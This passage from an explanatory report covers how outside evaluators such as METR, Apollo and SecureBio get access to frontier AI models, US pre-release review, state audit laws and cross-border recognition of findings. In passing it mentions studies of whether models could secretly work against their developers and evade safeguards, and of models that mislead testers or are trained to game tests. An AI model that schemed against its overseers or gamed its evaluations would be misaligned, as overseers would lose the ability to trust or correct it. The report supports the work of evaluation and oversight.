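| Embedded team, since October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic can require only narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |

The last arrangement is clearly better for readers than the first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the newer arrangement in October, after the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. McCandlish described the study of Anthropic's pace as separate and much older, so its heavy redactions are not evidence of how the new terms will work.

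NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier will let evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic chooses the evaluator in every case.

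OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study how its models work internally.

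OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo independently establishes it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that it developed the terms with the assessors'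 input, to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that no standard yet exists for this kind of work.

### The US government's voluntary framework

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 working days, roughly what the EU Code allows for outside tests. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still fit the description.

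The government used compulsory powers in the same month. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. R&D World reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a group of "trusted partners" on 26 June, after the government asked it to limit the release.

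In October, the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. The order does not require developers to get a licence before selling a product. But a developer that has just seen a competitor lose two products for 19 days will hesitate to refuse a voluntary request. If refusing is too risky, the request works much like a condition of release.

A normal licensing system also has published criteria. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework. If officials asked the fictional developer to limit access to its model, the developer wouldn't know what to fix, because it couldn't tell whether 15 solved tasks were too many, whether the officials had used a better harness, or whether the score had mattered at all. Outsiders can't tell how much weight CAISI's tests carry in such decisions either.

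The government says companies take part voluntarily. The order states explicitly that it does not create a licensing requirement, and OpenAI received a request. President Trump's administration has generally encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The export-control action was compulsory, but the department took it under an existing power, and it ended within three weeks.

The government also has a reasonable case for acting quickly and with some secrecy. A new model can become dangerous much faster than Congress can pass a law, and developers could use detailed criteria to train for the tests. That risk would justify keeping the test questions secret, but not who makes the decision, what kinds of ability concern the government or how a company can challenge the result. Without public rules on these points, officials could also treat two equally dangerous models differently, and nobody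 outside the government could show it.

### State laws, and who may carry out the audits

State laws mostly require developers to disclose information. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require both from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. The act covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The fictional developer stood to lose $50 million by wrongly holding back its model, so a fine of that size would not influence it much, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

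Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit can reveal that a company broke its own rules, but it will usually come too late to affect the decision on a particular model.

Illinois names nobody to approve auditors, so each developer will have to find an auditor that counts as competent and financially independent. METR has relevant experience, but it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, so it would have to work for free or change its policy. Accounting firms know how to collect evidence and take responsibility for a written opinion, but few of their staff know how a language model's behavior can mislead a tester. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is working with Anthropic on evaluations. If Anthropic pays for that work, Faculty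 might struggle to show that it is independent enough to audit Anthropic.

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published in the newsletter fathomai, quotes Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI. Brown would build accreditation first because clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN adds that people use "AI audit" for very different jobs, from checking a company's procedures to testing a system for bias. An Illinois audit that only compared documents with a framework could be accurate without showing whether a model solved 15 tasks or 24.

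Liability is another obstacle to Illinois getting the auditors it needs. If an auditor approves a developer's work and the model later causes great harm, it is largely unclear whether the auditor, the developer or the business using the model would have to pay. Large firms may decline to do audits for that reason, and small firms may accept because they have little to lose.

The number of staff needed for audits should be manageable by 2028. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. If Illinois required ten such audits a year, they would take 275 person-weeks, or about six full-time staff working 46 weeks each. Audits covering four subjects in the same depth would need about 24 staff. Enough people exist to do this work, but many already work for AI developers or evaluate models before release.

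### Findings that cross borders

A water-testing laboratory can often use one accreditation in many countries, because national accreditation bodies inspect one another and agree to treat each other's accredited laboratories as equivalent to their own. There appears to be no such agreement for AI evaluations, and before making one, countries would need accredited evaluators whose work they could recognise.

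Governments cooperate on evaluation, but none of the arrangements described here obliges one government to accept another's conclusion about a model. UK AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and began joint tests, and the International Network brings together nine countries and the EU to improve evaluation methods. METR, which is based in the United States, advises the EU's AI Office. Under the EU Code, outside evaluators qualify mainly on expertise and independence, so a company could probably use a qualified American or British team.

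UK AISI and CAISI each had about a week or less to test Claude Opus 4.5, and again to test Opus 4.6. If they accepted each other's automated test results, they could save time by having one spend its week on biology and the other on cyberattacks. But both might then miss a flaw that a second, independent test would have found, so they would still need to repeat a sample of each other's work.

Officials in other countries can use a finding that a model is dangerous more easily than a finding that it is safe. When UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the institute's simulated company network, officials anywhere could treat the result as a reason to act. If the model had failed, a foreign regulator would need to know which version the institute had tested, with which harness and how large a token budget. The confidentiality agreements that gave the institute access to the model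 might prevent it from sharing those details.
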